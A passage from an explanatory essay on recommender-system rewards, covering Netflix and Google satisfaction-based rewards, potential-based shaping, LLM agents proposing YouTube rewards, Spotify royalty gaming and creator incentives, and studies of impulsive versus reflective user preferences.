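Pan and colleagues at Netflix acknowledge that the predictions rest entirely on observed behaviour, so a complicated formula based on early viewing could in principle replace them. But predictions let the team define a simple reward in terms of a thumbs-up and leave the messy link between early viewing and thumbs to a model, which can also correct for biases in who gives feedback.

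### Why a better model can make things worse

Netflix's engineers often improve a model's inputs or architecture and get better results on past data, but then see no change or even a loss in the A/B test. Pan and colleagues at Netflix attribute this to a reward that doesn't fully match long-term satisfaction.

Suppose a film has a misleading cover, and 10% of members would play it. A crude model predicts 10% for everyone and rarely puts the film first. A more accurate model identifies the members with a 40% chance of playing the film because of its cover and puts it at the top of their page. Plays go up, but more people spend an evening on a film they don't enjoy. The larger networks that stopped a car on the ramp in the traffic simulation failed in a similar way.

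Netflix's remedy is to keep the better model and adjust the reward until the A/B test is positive. This is sensible, but each extra attempt raises the chance of a false positive. If a team tests 20 rewards that make no real difference, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Running a second A/B test on the winning reward would guard against this. The post gives no figures for how much any reward change helped.

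### Asking users whether they were satisfied

A platform can survey users instead of waiting for them to volunteer an opinion. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, did this on one of Google's large recommendation platforms. They asked each surveyed user to rate an item from her recent history on a scale of 1 to 5. User studies suggested that a 4 or 5 meant she was satisfied.

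The answers provide information that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. In more than two million rated interactions, people who gave higher ratings had usually finished more of the item. But ratings varied widely among people who had finished the same share, so completion alone is a rough guide to whether someone was glad to have watched.

The platform asks about only a small fraction of what people watch, and only about 2% of its surveys get an answer, so there are thousands of engagement signals for every rating. Adding the ratings to the reward only where they exist would hardly affect the recommender. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore used imputation, which means filling in missing values. They trained a model to predict the chance that a user would have rated each item she consumed 4 or 5. The model uses the item, its creator, the time she spent on the item, and a summary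 of her history and context.

The recommender itself learns with REINFORCE, an RL method that adjusts the probability of each choice directly. The policy gives every item a score and turns the scores into probabilities. After the system shows an item, training changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

$$R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where s_t is the user's situation, a_t is the item and R_t is the discounted sum of rewards from that step onwards. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the item more likely, and R_t sets the size of the move. Suppose two videos each have a 50% chance, the system shows the first, and the learning rate is 0.1. A reward of 1 raises the first video's chance to about 52%, and a reward of 4 raises it to about 60%. A reward of 0 leaves it at 50%, although the video can still lose ground later as others earn rewards. Google's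 system learns from recommendations that older policies made, so it also reweights each example, much as off-policy evaluation does.

Christakopoulou and colleagues multiplied the engagement reward by a satisfaction term instead of adding the two. In a sum, enough viewing time can make up for any amount of dissatisfaction. They tried two versions of the term, which this invented example compares:

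| | Video X | Video Y |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 10 | 20 |
| Predicted chance of satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Minutes × chance | 9 | 12 |
| The same, but 0 if the chance is below 0.75 | 9 | 0 |

Simple multiplication still favours video Y. In live tests, simple multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly raise satisfying engagement. The version with a cut-off at 0.75 worked considerably better. The cut-off stops long viewing from outweighing doubtful satisfaction.

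The main A/B test ran for over a month and compared this reward with one based only on engagement.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The changes are small partly because the new reward trained only one of several systems that propose candidates, and a separate model still chose the final list. The first two rows depend on predictions of satisfaction from a different model than the one in the reward, but that model also relies on surveys. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are stronger evidence, since they weren't used to train the satisfaction model. The paper doesn't report retention or total engagement, so it doesn't show whether users stayed longer or what the platform gave up.

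### Who answers the survey?

Google showed the surveys uniformly to all users, but users chose whether to answer, and most answers were high. Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest that people tend to respond when they liked the item, which could make the model rate almost everything as satisfying.

Low ratings received three to five times as much weight in training, which made the model better at telling satisfying items from unsatisfying ones. The predictions were then rescaled to match the proportions in the survey answers. This rescaling is necessary after the reweighting, but it also restores any bias in who answered the survey.

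Suppose users are satisfied with 60% of what they watch, and 3% of satisfied users answer compared with 1% of unsatisfied ones. The share of satisfied answers is then

$$\frac{0.60\times0.03}{0.60\times0.03+0.40\times0.01}\approx 82\%$$

A model that matches the answers perfectly would predict 82% for an item that satisfies 60% of its viewers, so the item would pass the 0.75 cut-off. Any item that satisfies more than half of its viewers would pass. If the bias is the same for all items, the order of the predictions is still right, and the team can correct for the bias by raising the cut-off. A bias that varies between items does more damage. If unhappy viewers of news videos answer as often as happy ones, but unhappy viewers of comedy leave without answering, comedy will look more satisfying than it is.

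More answers of the same kind would not fix this. A platform could follow up with a random sample of people who ignored the survey, or pay some users to rate everything they are asked about, and compare their ratings with the model's predictions. Even then, the survey covers only items people chose to consume, so it can't show whether they would have enjoyed the items they passed over.

### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

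Christakopoulou and colleagues call their method reward shaping. In RL, the term covers any extra reward that guides a learner, and such rewards have backfired before. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture on a paper of the same name, describes one case. In the 1990s, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It learned to circle the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

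The paper behind the lecture is Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It gives a form of shaping that can't change which policy is best. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and adds this bonus whenever the system moves from state s to state s′:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In potential-based shaping, a bicycle's potential might rise as it gets closer to the goal. Riding closer adds a bonus to the reward, and riding away subtracts it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that an agent can't gain a net bonus by looping back to the state where it started.

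The proof is short. Over a long sequence of steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the remaining term depends only on the starting state. The policy can't affect that state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount.

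Suppose a music service sets the potential to 5 once a user has saved a song and 0 before that, with a γ of 0.9. On the day of the save, the system receives a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Each later day subtracts 0.5 (0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5), and the discounted total of these deductions, measured from the day of the save, is exactly 4.5. The system therefore gets reward earlier, but the total doesn't increase. An ordinary bonus of 5 points per save has no later deductions to offset it, so it can make the system prefer songs that people save and never play.

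Ng and colleagues also show that the condition is necessary, apart from rescaling the whole reward. Any other kind of bonus can lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the problem. Google's satisfaction term doesn't meet the condition, because it multiplies the engagement reward and is meant to change which videos the system recommends. The variety reward from the earlier Google study looks closer, since it depends on a difference between two states of the user's history, but it also multiplies the reward. Most of what recommender researchers call shaping changes the objective in this way.

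Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy under the original reward, whether or not that reward is any good. If a platform rewards clicks and clicks are the wrong goal, adding a potential will at best help the system learn to maximize clicks sooner. Shaping doesn't help a contextual bandit, because with γ at 0 the bonus is −Φ(s), which is the same for every item the bandit could choose.

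Potential-based shaping could help an RL system with a good reward that comes late. A platform could reward a subscription renewal and use the predicted chance of renewal as the potential, so that each day's bonus reflects the change in the forecast. A poor forecast would not change the best policy, but it could slow learning. Wiewiora proves that for Q-learning, an RL method that keeps a running estimate of each action's future reward, the bonus has the same effect as starting from different estimates, and bad starting estimates can delay learning a great deal. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the renewals themselves remain in the reward. A platform that can't wait for renewals and trains on the forecast alone is using an ordinary proxy, without that guarantee.

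### Learning the weights from a long-run metric

Jeunen and colleagues learn the weights. Their video recommender predicts nine responses for each item, including likes, shares, favourites and whether the user will end the session. The company originally searched for the weights that gave the highest correlation with retention, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of A/B tests. This worked, but it was slow and expensive because there are so many possible combinations of weights.

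The new method treats a whole set of weights as one action. Noise is then a much smaller problem than it is for single recommendations, because the weights affect everything a user sees and there are only nine numbers to choose. For three weeks, the team gave each of 4.5 million users randomly altered weights and recorded what the users did.

Jeunen and colleagues recommend drawing each random weight from a normal distribution, which keeps more of the draws near the current weights than drawing evenly from a range around each current value. With eight weights drawn evenly, only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the draws keep every weight within the inner 80% of its range. Most of the data would then come from extreme combinations, although the team is mainly interested in modest changes.

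The team can then estimate how any new set of weights would perform. No user received exactly those weights, so the method averages the outcomes of users whose weights were similar, with the closest counting most. A narrow definition of "similar" leaves few users and a noisy estimate, while a wide one includes nearly everybody, so the estimate barely depends on the new weights. To avoid choosing weights that performed well by chance, the method picks the set with the highest lower confidence limit, and it widens the interval when the estimate depends on few users. In simulations, this correction cut the data needed for reliable intervals by a factor of up to 60.

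Even with 4.5 million users, retention was too noisy to learn from directly. The estimate for the chosen weights was positive, but its confidence interval included increases of up to 300%, which no change of ranking could plausibly produce. The team therefore set the weights using a learned metric, a mix of signals fitted to past A/B tests to detect real differences with fewer users. Because this metric is itself a stand-in for the long-run goal, any mistake in it carries over to the weights.

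On this metric, the new weights did significantly better than the random ones in the offline data. Two-week A/B tests then compared learned weights with the production weights on two video platforms. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, adjusted for the number of metrics.

| Measure | Platform A: one set of weights | Platform B: separate weights for each feed |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the test | 6.4 million | 10 million |
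| Learned metric | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Users who return the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time in the app | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The learned metric rose on both platforms, so the offline method worked as designed. The evidence for retention is weaker. Retention, measured here as coming back the next day, rose significantly only on platform B, where the lower limit is close to zero. Platform B also had separate weights for each feed, so we can't tell whether the feeds or the platform made the difference. Still, hand-tuned weights are hard to beat, and doing so with one round of random data is a good result.

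### Rewards that language models propose

Even when the weights are learned, a person still has to choose the signals and the form of the formula. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's language model, to do part of this work. The agents work on YouTube's recommender, where about 100 signals could go into the reward, including watch time, survey answers and measures of retention.

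One agent looks for ideas by running queries on user logs. It might find that people spend longer watching videos that get shared. It then edits the code that defines the reward and trains a model on the result. Other agents change the model's architecture or training method, and for those changes a lower prediction error is a fair sign of progress. But prediction error is useless for comparing rewards, because some rewards are easier to predict without being better. A reward of 1 for every video would be perfectly predictable, but the system would learn nothing from it. Clicks are also easier to predict than a mix of clicks and satisfaction.

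A proposed reward therefore has to pass a different series of checks:

- On past data, the new model's predictions must line up with a behaviour that the team values, such as watching for a long time.
- A second agent ranks the candidates, taking into account how earlier ones did in live tests, and only the top few go on to an A/B test.
- The live test measures YouTube's main business metrics, and the agent's instructions include limits on others, for example that one of them must not rise by more than 1%.
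- Engineers review the results at the end.

One successful proposal multiplied the existing reward by a new factor that reflects whether the user is actively engaging with the site. The published code doesn't reveal the signal, but the factor seems to start at 1 and fall towards a minimum as some quantity grows, which would fit a discount for passive viewing. The agents also tuned four settings of the existing reward in two weeks, after engineers had tried for months to find settings that improved both YouTube as a whole and the part of the site where the recommender runs. This tuning used only live tests, without the check on past data.

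| Change to the reward | Effect across YouTube | Effect on that part of the site |
|---|---|---|
| New factor for active engagement | +0.05% (0.02% to 0.08%) | +0.17% (0.13% to 0.22%) |
| Four tuned settings | +0.05% (0.01% to 0.08%) | +0.21% (0.13% to 0.29%) |

Wang and colleagues at YouTube report that the agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for engineers. With that many attempts, some will look good by luck, and the intervals in the table don't appear to be adjusted for this. The local gains are large enough relative to their intervals that luck probably doesn't explain them. The gains across YouTube are less certain, especially for the tuned settings, and they matter more because a local gain may just take viewing from elsewhere on the site.

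The limit on how far a metric may rise is a line in the agent's prompt, so the engineers' review is an important second check. The paper doesn't name the business metrics or describe what else the reviewers look for. If the reviewers see only the metrics that guided the search, a reward that harms users in a way those metrics don't measure could pass every check.

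## How do artists and other creators respond to what is rewarded?

Experiments on recommenders usually treat the catalogue as fixed. But musicians and podcasters choose what to upload, and many earn money from plays. A reward that works well on today's songs may work less well once artists tailor their songs to it.

Spotify counts a song stream at 30 seconds, according to its *How your streams are counted*, so the same threshold that serves as a recommender's reward also helps determine what artists earn. Spotify pays royalties by "streamshare" rather than a fixed price per stream. If an artist's recordings account for 1% of a country's streams in a month, whoever holds the rights receives 1% of that month's recording royalties there.

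The royalty rule and the recommender's scoring rule reward different things. Cutting a song into several tracks can earn more royalties, but it would not have helped a playlist with Spotify's home-page bandit, which scored each playlist it showed as one success or one failure. Artists can look up the royalty rule but mostly have to guess what the recommender learns from. So when an artist shortens a song to collect more royalties, that is evidence of how artists respond to payment rather than to the recommender.

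### What a cut-off pays for

Suppose 1,000 people start a four-minute song, 800 are still listening at 30 seconds, and 400 are still listening near the end. The artist has one more week to work on it. A catchier opening would keep 900 people past 30 seconds, which adds 100 streams. A better final chorus would keep 550 people listening until near the end but add no streams, because those listeners were already counted at 30 seconds.

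That underestimates the value of endings, because people replay songs they like. If the 150 extra finishers each replay the song once, the chorus earns more than the opening does. The incentive to focus on openings should therefore be strongest for music that people don't deliberately choose again, such as background playlists.

The artist can also cut the recording into four one-minute tracks that play in order. Each track then has its own 30-second mark.

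| Time in the recording | People still listening | Streams as one track | Streams as four tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 1:30 | 600 | – | 600 |
| 2:30 | 500 | – | 500 |
| 3:30 | 400 | – | 400 |
| Total | | 800 | 2,300 |

The same listening now produces almost three times as many streams. Because royalties come from a shared pool, the extra money comes from other artists. If an artist with 1% of all streams is the only one to switch to shorter tracks, her share rises to about 2.8%. If everyone switches, her share stays at 1%, and if everyone except her switches, it falls to about 0.35%. Each artist therefore has a reason to make shorter tracks, even though artists as a group gain nothing from them.

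### Silence and rain

In March 2014 the American funk band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of ten silent tracks, each 31 or 32 seconds long. The band asked fans to loop it while they slept and promised to spend the royalties on a free tour. Fact's *Silent album nets 20000 in Spotify royalties* (2014) reported around 5.5 million plays in seven weeks and a payout of $19,655.56, with about $1,100 more expected for copyright. Spotify removed the album in late April.

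Each play earned about 0.36 cents. Playing *Sleepify* for a seven-hour night produces roughly 800 plays, worth about $2.85, while playing four-minute songs produces 105, worth about 37 cents. The recommender had little to do with the album's plays, since the band recruited its listeners directly.

Other uploaders did the same thing less openly. *Spotify has had enough of people 'gaming the system' to make money* (Taylor, 2023) reported Spotify's complaint that some cut whale song and other background sounds into 30-second pieces and placed them one after another on playlists. People leave such playlists on for hours and don't notice the joins. From 2024, Spotify required noise recordings to last at least two minutes to earn royalties, and planned to pay a fraction of the music rate for them. *Spotify monetization eligibility and sales reports*, from the distributor Soundrop, gives the reduction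 as 80%.

Together, the two changes have cut the income from an hour of rain sounds by 95%. An hour of 30-second noise tracks used to produce 120 streams, against 20 for an hour of three-minute songs. An hour of two-minute noise tracks produces 30 streams, which at a fifth of the normal rate pay as much as 6 ordinary streams. The cut also applies to people who recorded rain because listeners wanted it.

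Ordinary songs still qualify at 30 seconds. For those, Spotify relies partly on a spam filter that looks for mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks. According to Mediaweek's *Spotify rolls out tougher AI safeguards*, the filter tags suspect tracks and stops the service recommending them. An artist who cuts up a song to collect more royalties may therefore lose recommendations.

### A second threshold

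Since April 2024, a track must also have had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months before its recording earns anything. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret so that nobody can aim for it (*Track monetization eligibility*). This secret minimum is unusual in a payment rule but sensible here, because a single fan looping a playlist can reach 1,000 streams in a night or two while still counting as only one listener.

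Spotify gives two reasons for the minimum. Tens of millions of tracks had between 1 and 1,000 streams a year and earned an average of $0.03 a month each. These payments added up to $40 million a year, but the money often never reached the artists because distributors and banks set minimum withdrawals and charge fees. The minimum also stops people from spreading fake plays over a huge number of tracks so that none looks popular enough to be suspicious.

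Like the 30-second rule, the minimum is a sharp cutoff. TuneCore, another distributor, gives the example of a track with 750 streams in its first month and 500 in its second, which earns royalties on the 500 but never on the 750. In CREATe's *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023), the competition lawyer Magali Eben notes that the rule makes professional artists' music count for more, which may raise competition-law issues if Spotify is dominant. The artists who gain receive little extra, since $40 million is about 0.4% of the $10 billion that Spotify paid out in 2024, but a musician with 900 plays per track loses all the royalties those recordings would have earned.

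### Fake listeners and AI-generated tracks

In artificial streaming, bots or hijacked accounts play tracks past 30 seconds to collect royalties without real listeners. The law firm Venable (2026) says streaming services are especially vulnerable because they divide a shared pool of money according to usage, so fake usage diverts money from legitimate creators.

An analysis by JPMorgan suggested that people could make money by looping their own 30-second track. Yahoo's *Spotify denies 30-second song royalty hack* reports that Daniel Ek, then Spotify's chief executive, replied that royalties don't work that way, and that the company said it removes artificial streams before payouts become significant. Pooling changes what a stream is worth, but one more stream still increases the uploader's share, as *Sleepify* demonstrated, so the protection comes from detecting artificial streams rather than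 from how royalties are calculated.

Fake plays can also lead a recommender to rate a track as popular and start showing it to real people. Under Spotify's policy, the artificial streams it detects don't earn royalties, count towards charts or help a track in its recommendation algorithms, but those it fails to detect still can.

Generative AI has made the tracks for this scheme almost free to produce. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* reports that Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, up from the 75,000 it reported in April. On peak days they made up more than half of all new music. Yet AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*, gives a figure of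 8% for the whole catalogue. If AI tracks have 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, genuine listening to them is about 0.3% of all streams.

Deezer's own recommender can hardly be attracting these uploads. The company has excluded AI-generated tracks from its recommendations since 2025, more than 42 million of them by August 2026 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*), and uploads kept rising anyway. But uploaders usually send a track to many services at once, so they may be hoping for recommendations elsewhere. In October 2026, nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). One track was enough to be counted, and nobody knows how many of these people found the track through a recommendation. All these figures depend on Deezer's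 detector, which the company sells to others.

Spotify has reported a similar flood of "spammy" tracks. It removed more than 75 million of them in the year to September 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. The service hosts well over 100 million tracks.

### Have ordinary songs changed?

Fraud and stunts show that some people respond to the rule. It is harder to tell whether it has changed how ordinary musicians write.

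Rolling Stone UK's *Spotify change playlist rules after clash with UK indie band* describes a band that protested low royalties by making a record of 30-second songs, reasoning that a longer song pays no more. The record had 600,000 streams. The bandleader says Spotify told him that shorter songs were the future, pointed to TikTok, and said he could now pitch 30-second tracks for its playlists, which had previously rejected them as too short. If he is right, a song length the band chose because of royalties also became eligible for playlist promotion.

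Ek has acknowledged that songs are getting shorter, but said the most popular ones still last around four minutes. If the royalty rule were the main influence on hits, they should be much shorter, since a two-minute song earns as much per play as a four-minute one.

Song introductions have become much shorter, but probably not because of Spotify alone. The music researcher Hubert Léveillé Gauvin measured 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found that the average introduction had shrunk from more than 20 seconds to about 5. Spotify reached the United States only in 2011, so it cannot explain a trend that runs through the whole period. Radio listeners could always change the station, CD players and downloads made skipping easier, and popular genres changed. Streaming may have strengthened songwriters' existing habit of shortening introductions.

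Spotify's 2024 rules offer a better test because they raised the payment cut-off for noise recordings to two minutes but left it at 30 seconds for music. If pay determines length, new noise tracks should cluster just above two minutes, while song lengths should continue as before. A general decline in attention spans would not produce that pattern. However, this test would only show the effect of payment. To measure the effect of the recommender, a platform would have to change the recommender's reward for some creators but not others, and tell them about the change.

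### Competing for the recommendation

Theory can at least suggest how creators would respond. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), by Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier, analyses a game in which creators decide how much to invest in quality and how much in tricks that raise engagement, and the platform recommends whatever gets the most engagement.

In a simplified version, two musicians each make one song for the same listener. A song with quality q and bait b costs q + c × b to make, where c is less than 1 because bait is cheaper than quality. The recommender picks the song with the higher reward, q + b, and its maker earns 1. The song is worth q − b to the listener. If that value is negative, the listener leaves at once and nobody earns anything.

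Since bait is the cheaper way to raise the reward, each musician uses as much as the listener will tolerate, so b = q. A reward of r then costs

$$\frac{r}{2}+c\,\frac{r}{2}=\frac{(1+c)\,r}{2}$$

Neither musician can settle on a predictable r, because the other would go slightly higher and win. In equilibrium each picks r at random, with every value between 0 and 2/(1 + c) equally likely. The chance of winning with a reward of r is then exactly equal to its cost, so no choice beats any other. The average quality of a song is

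$$\mathbb{E}[q]=\frac{1}{2(1+c)}$$

| How the platform ranks songs | Average quality of all songs | Average quality of the recommended song | Its value to the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| By reward, cheap bait (c = 0.2) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0 |
| By reward, expensive bait (c = 0.8) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0 |
| By quality alone | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Quality and bait rise together here, because a song with a lot of bait has to be good enough to keep the listener. Immorlica and colleagues found the same correlation in Twitter data. A platform could easily conclude from its logs that bait is a sign of quality.

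Making bait harder to produce also lowers quality. Musicians then compete less hard for a high reward, and they cut back on both bait and quality. The full model has this result too.

The competition can leave the listener worse off than random choice would. Suppose every song gives her 0.2 of value before anyone adds quality or bait. Under random choice, neither musician has a reason to add bait, so she gets 0.2. When the platform ranks by reward, the 0.2 lets the musicians add more bait before she leaves, and they use up nearly all of it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* proves, in a more general setting, that engagement-based ranking can do worse for users than random recommendations.

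The model assumes that musicians know exactly what the platform rewards, care only about being recommended and have no reputation to lose. Real musicians also sell concert tickets, which gives them a reason to make songs people are glad to have heard. But listeners often recognise bait only after pressing play, so they tolerate more of it than the listener in the model does.

Platforms can't solve this by ranking on quality, because they can't observe it. A reward for lasting listening, like the one Spotify tested on podcasts, comes closer to tracking quality, because people rarely return to a show that tricked them. But creators could adapt to that reward too. It counts the days on which a listener returns, so a podcaster could split a weekly one-hour episode into five 12-minute episodes and release one each weekday. A loyal listener would then return on about 42 of the next 59 days instead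 of 8, while listening for the same total time.

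## If the reward predicts retention well, do users get what they value?

A reward can predict retention perfectly even if users don't get what they value. The platform's goal of bringing people back overlaps a lot with users' goal of spending their time well, because people tend to drop services that give them nothing. But some users return out of a habit they would rather not have. A listener who opens an app every night, stays for an hour and then wishes she had gone to bed is a success by any measure of retention.

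### Impulsive and reflective preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) treats each user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts only to the item in front of her, while the reflective one plans ahead, knowing that the impulsive one will sometimes take over. The platform in the model wants to make users happy but can observe only how much they consume. The paper compares it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although the guest who emptied it was hoping he wouldn't.

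The user views items one after another. While she is interested, each item is worth v on average to her reflective self, and after each item she stays interested with probability q. Each item also takes time she could have spent on something else worth W. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

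On average she views 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) items after she has had enough:

$$\text{engagement}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{welfare}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If her welfare would be negative, she doesn't visit at all. Here is an example with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
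| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | None, because she stops visiting | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, her visits get longer until she abruptly quits. Engagement peaks at six items, where visiting is worth nothing to her. A five-item visit is worth 1 to her if it comes from moreishness, but 10 if it comes from better content, with q at 0.8 and no moreishness. The platform can't tell these two cases apart by the length of the visit.

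Kleinberg and colleagues prove a condition for this kind of conflict. If the content that maximises engagement gives the user less welfare than other content the platform could offer, it must either be more moreish (better at keeping her watching on impulse) than the best content for her, or hold her interest for longer while being worth less per item. The second case can arise even if she never watches on impulse. Suppose each video takes up time worth 1 to her. One short repair video that is worth 5 and solves her problem gives her a welfare of 4. A five-part series that solves the same problem, with each part worth 1.5, gives her 2.5 and the platform five times the engagement.

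Moreish content isn't always harmful under this condition, because it can also be more enjoyable. If v in the first example is 3 + 2p, so that it rises with moreishness, welfare rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and all items are worth about the same, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best welfare available.

### Users can leave

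Retention is a better guide to welfare than the length of a visit, because people with something better to do stay away from content that traps them. Suppose the value of their alternatives, W, is spread evenly between 0 and 3 across potential users, with v and q as before:

| Moreishness (p) | Share of people who visit | Items per visit | Items per potential user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
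| 0.5 | 67% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 6 | 2 |

A team that tracks only the length of visits sees it triple and misses that two-thirds of the visitors have left. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest comparing visit length with the number of visitors. Tracking retention discourages clickbait in the same way. In the earlier example, the RL system stopped recommending songs that listeners regretted playing if enough listeners left.

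This protection is real but weak. A visit just has to be slightly better than the alternative, so a user may keep coming back while getting only a small part of the value she could have had. The users who stay are also those with the worst alternatives.

The model also assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly judges what the visit will be worth. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that content shared by a friend on another service can bypass this decision. A notification presumably can too. Their model leaves out habit formation, though they cite research by Hunt Allcott and others suggesting that it plays a major role in overconsumption. If opening the app has become a habit, retention, like session length, partly measures the impulsive self.

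A platform can look for the problem by asking people after each visit how satisfied they were. In the model, satisfaction eventually rises with the length of the visit if q is greater than p, and eventually falls if p is greater than q. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. The gap is useful for diagnosis but would make a bad reward, because it is zero for someone who never visits.

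Another test is to suggest a break, since users continuing on impulse are more likely to leave than those still interested.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what a ranking algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed.

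Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet, reported how it made them feel and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how they now felt about each political side. The table gives the differences between the engagement-based timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
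|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Authors' hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' own anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

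Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. Participants also wanted its tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, so the study doesn't show that engagement was useless as a guide. For political tweets, however, the ranking picked angrier ones that participants wanted less. Impulsive reading might explain this, but the study didn't observe people reading their timelines in the ordinary way, so it can't confirm that explanation.

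### The trade-offs of giving people what they ask for

The researchers also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then built the timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets. Participants' higher ratings for these tweets are expected because the method selects for them, so the interesting results are the side effects.

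Compared with Twitter's ranking, the tweets contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. They were also less partisan, but almost entirely because tweets from the other political side disappeared. They were less hostile because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' opinions of the two sides didn't differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking.

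Tweets could get only three scores, so many tied, and the simulation broke ties at random. When Milli and colleagues instead favoured the less hostile tweets in a tie, hostility fell greatly and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. This suggests that a platform could respect stated preferences and still avoid some of their worst effects.

Nobody used either of these timelines, so the study doesn't show whether they would keep people on Twitter. The pool of tweets was also very small, and about half of it came from the engagement-based ranking. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets might find civil ones from the other political side that readers would welcome. The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56% versus 43%).

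Users' stated preferences don't always favour people like themselves. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and others, which found that ranking by engagement increased exposure to people of the user's own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. The pattern was reversed for politics. People may well prefer their own political side on reflection, not just on impulse.

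Kleinberg and colleagues define welfare by what a user wants on reflection, which I think is reasonable for the listener who stays up too late. It's less obviously right for someone who tells a survey that she wants documentaries, then watches a comedy and is glad she did. Her answer may describe the person she would like to be. If so, the platform can learn something from her choice that it can't learn from the survey.

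### Training the ranking on stated interest

Platforms have nonetheless begun to use such answers in ranking, as Google did with its survey-based reward. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent case from Facebook's short-video feed. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), randomised surveys in the feed ask users, "How well does this video match your interests?", and users answer on a five-point scale. Meta says its recommendations had previously achieved only 48.3% alignment with people's true interests, Social Media Today reports.

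Like Google, Meta (2026) trains a model to fill in the missing survey answers. The model's inputs include the ranking system's existing predictions of users' actions. It therefore still relies heavily on behaviour, but uses it to predict how users would answer the survey.

Meta says that the new model surfaces more niche, high-quality videos and has raised engagement, retention and satisfaction. If so, the change served both the platform's goal and the users'. In the two-self model, better content would have that effect, whereas content that was only more moreish would lengthen visits and lower satisfaction. But Meta built the system, and outsiders can't easily check its claim.

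The survey question also covers only part of what users value. A cyclist who watches cycling videos until two in the morning could truthfully give each one the top score. Meta would have to ask about the whole visit to find out whether she wanted to spend the night that way.

### Earning more by changing the user

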